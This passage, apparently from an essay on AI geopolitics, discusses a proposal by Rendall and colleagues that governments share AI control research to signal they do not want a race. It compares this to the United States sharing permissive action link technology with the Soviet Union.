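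If actions are more convincing than words, a government that wants to calm a rival should do more than make reassuring speeches. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on how to keep advanced AI under control. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing safety research would signal that a country did not want a race, and it would make the rival's AI less dangerous even if the rival was not convinced.
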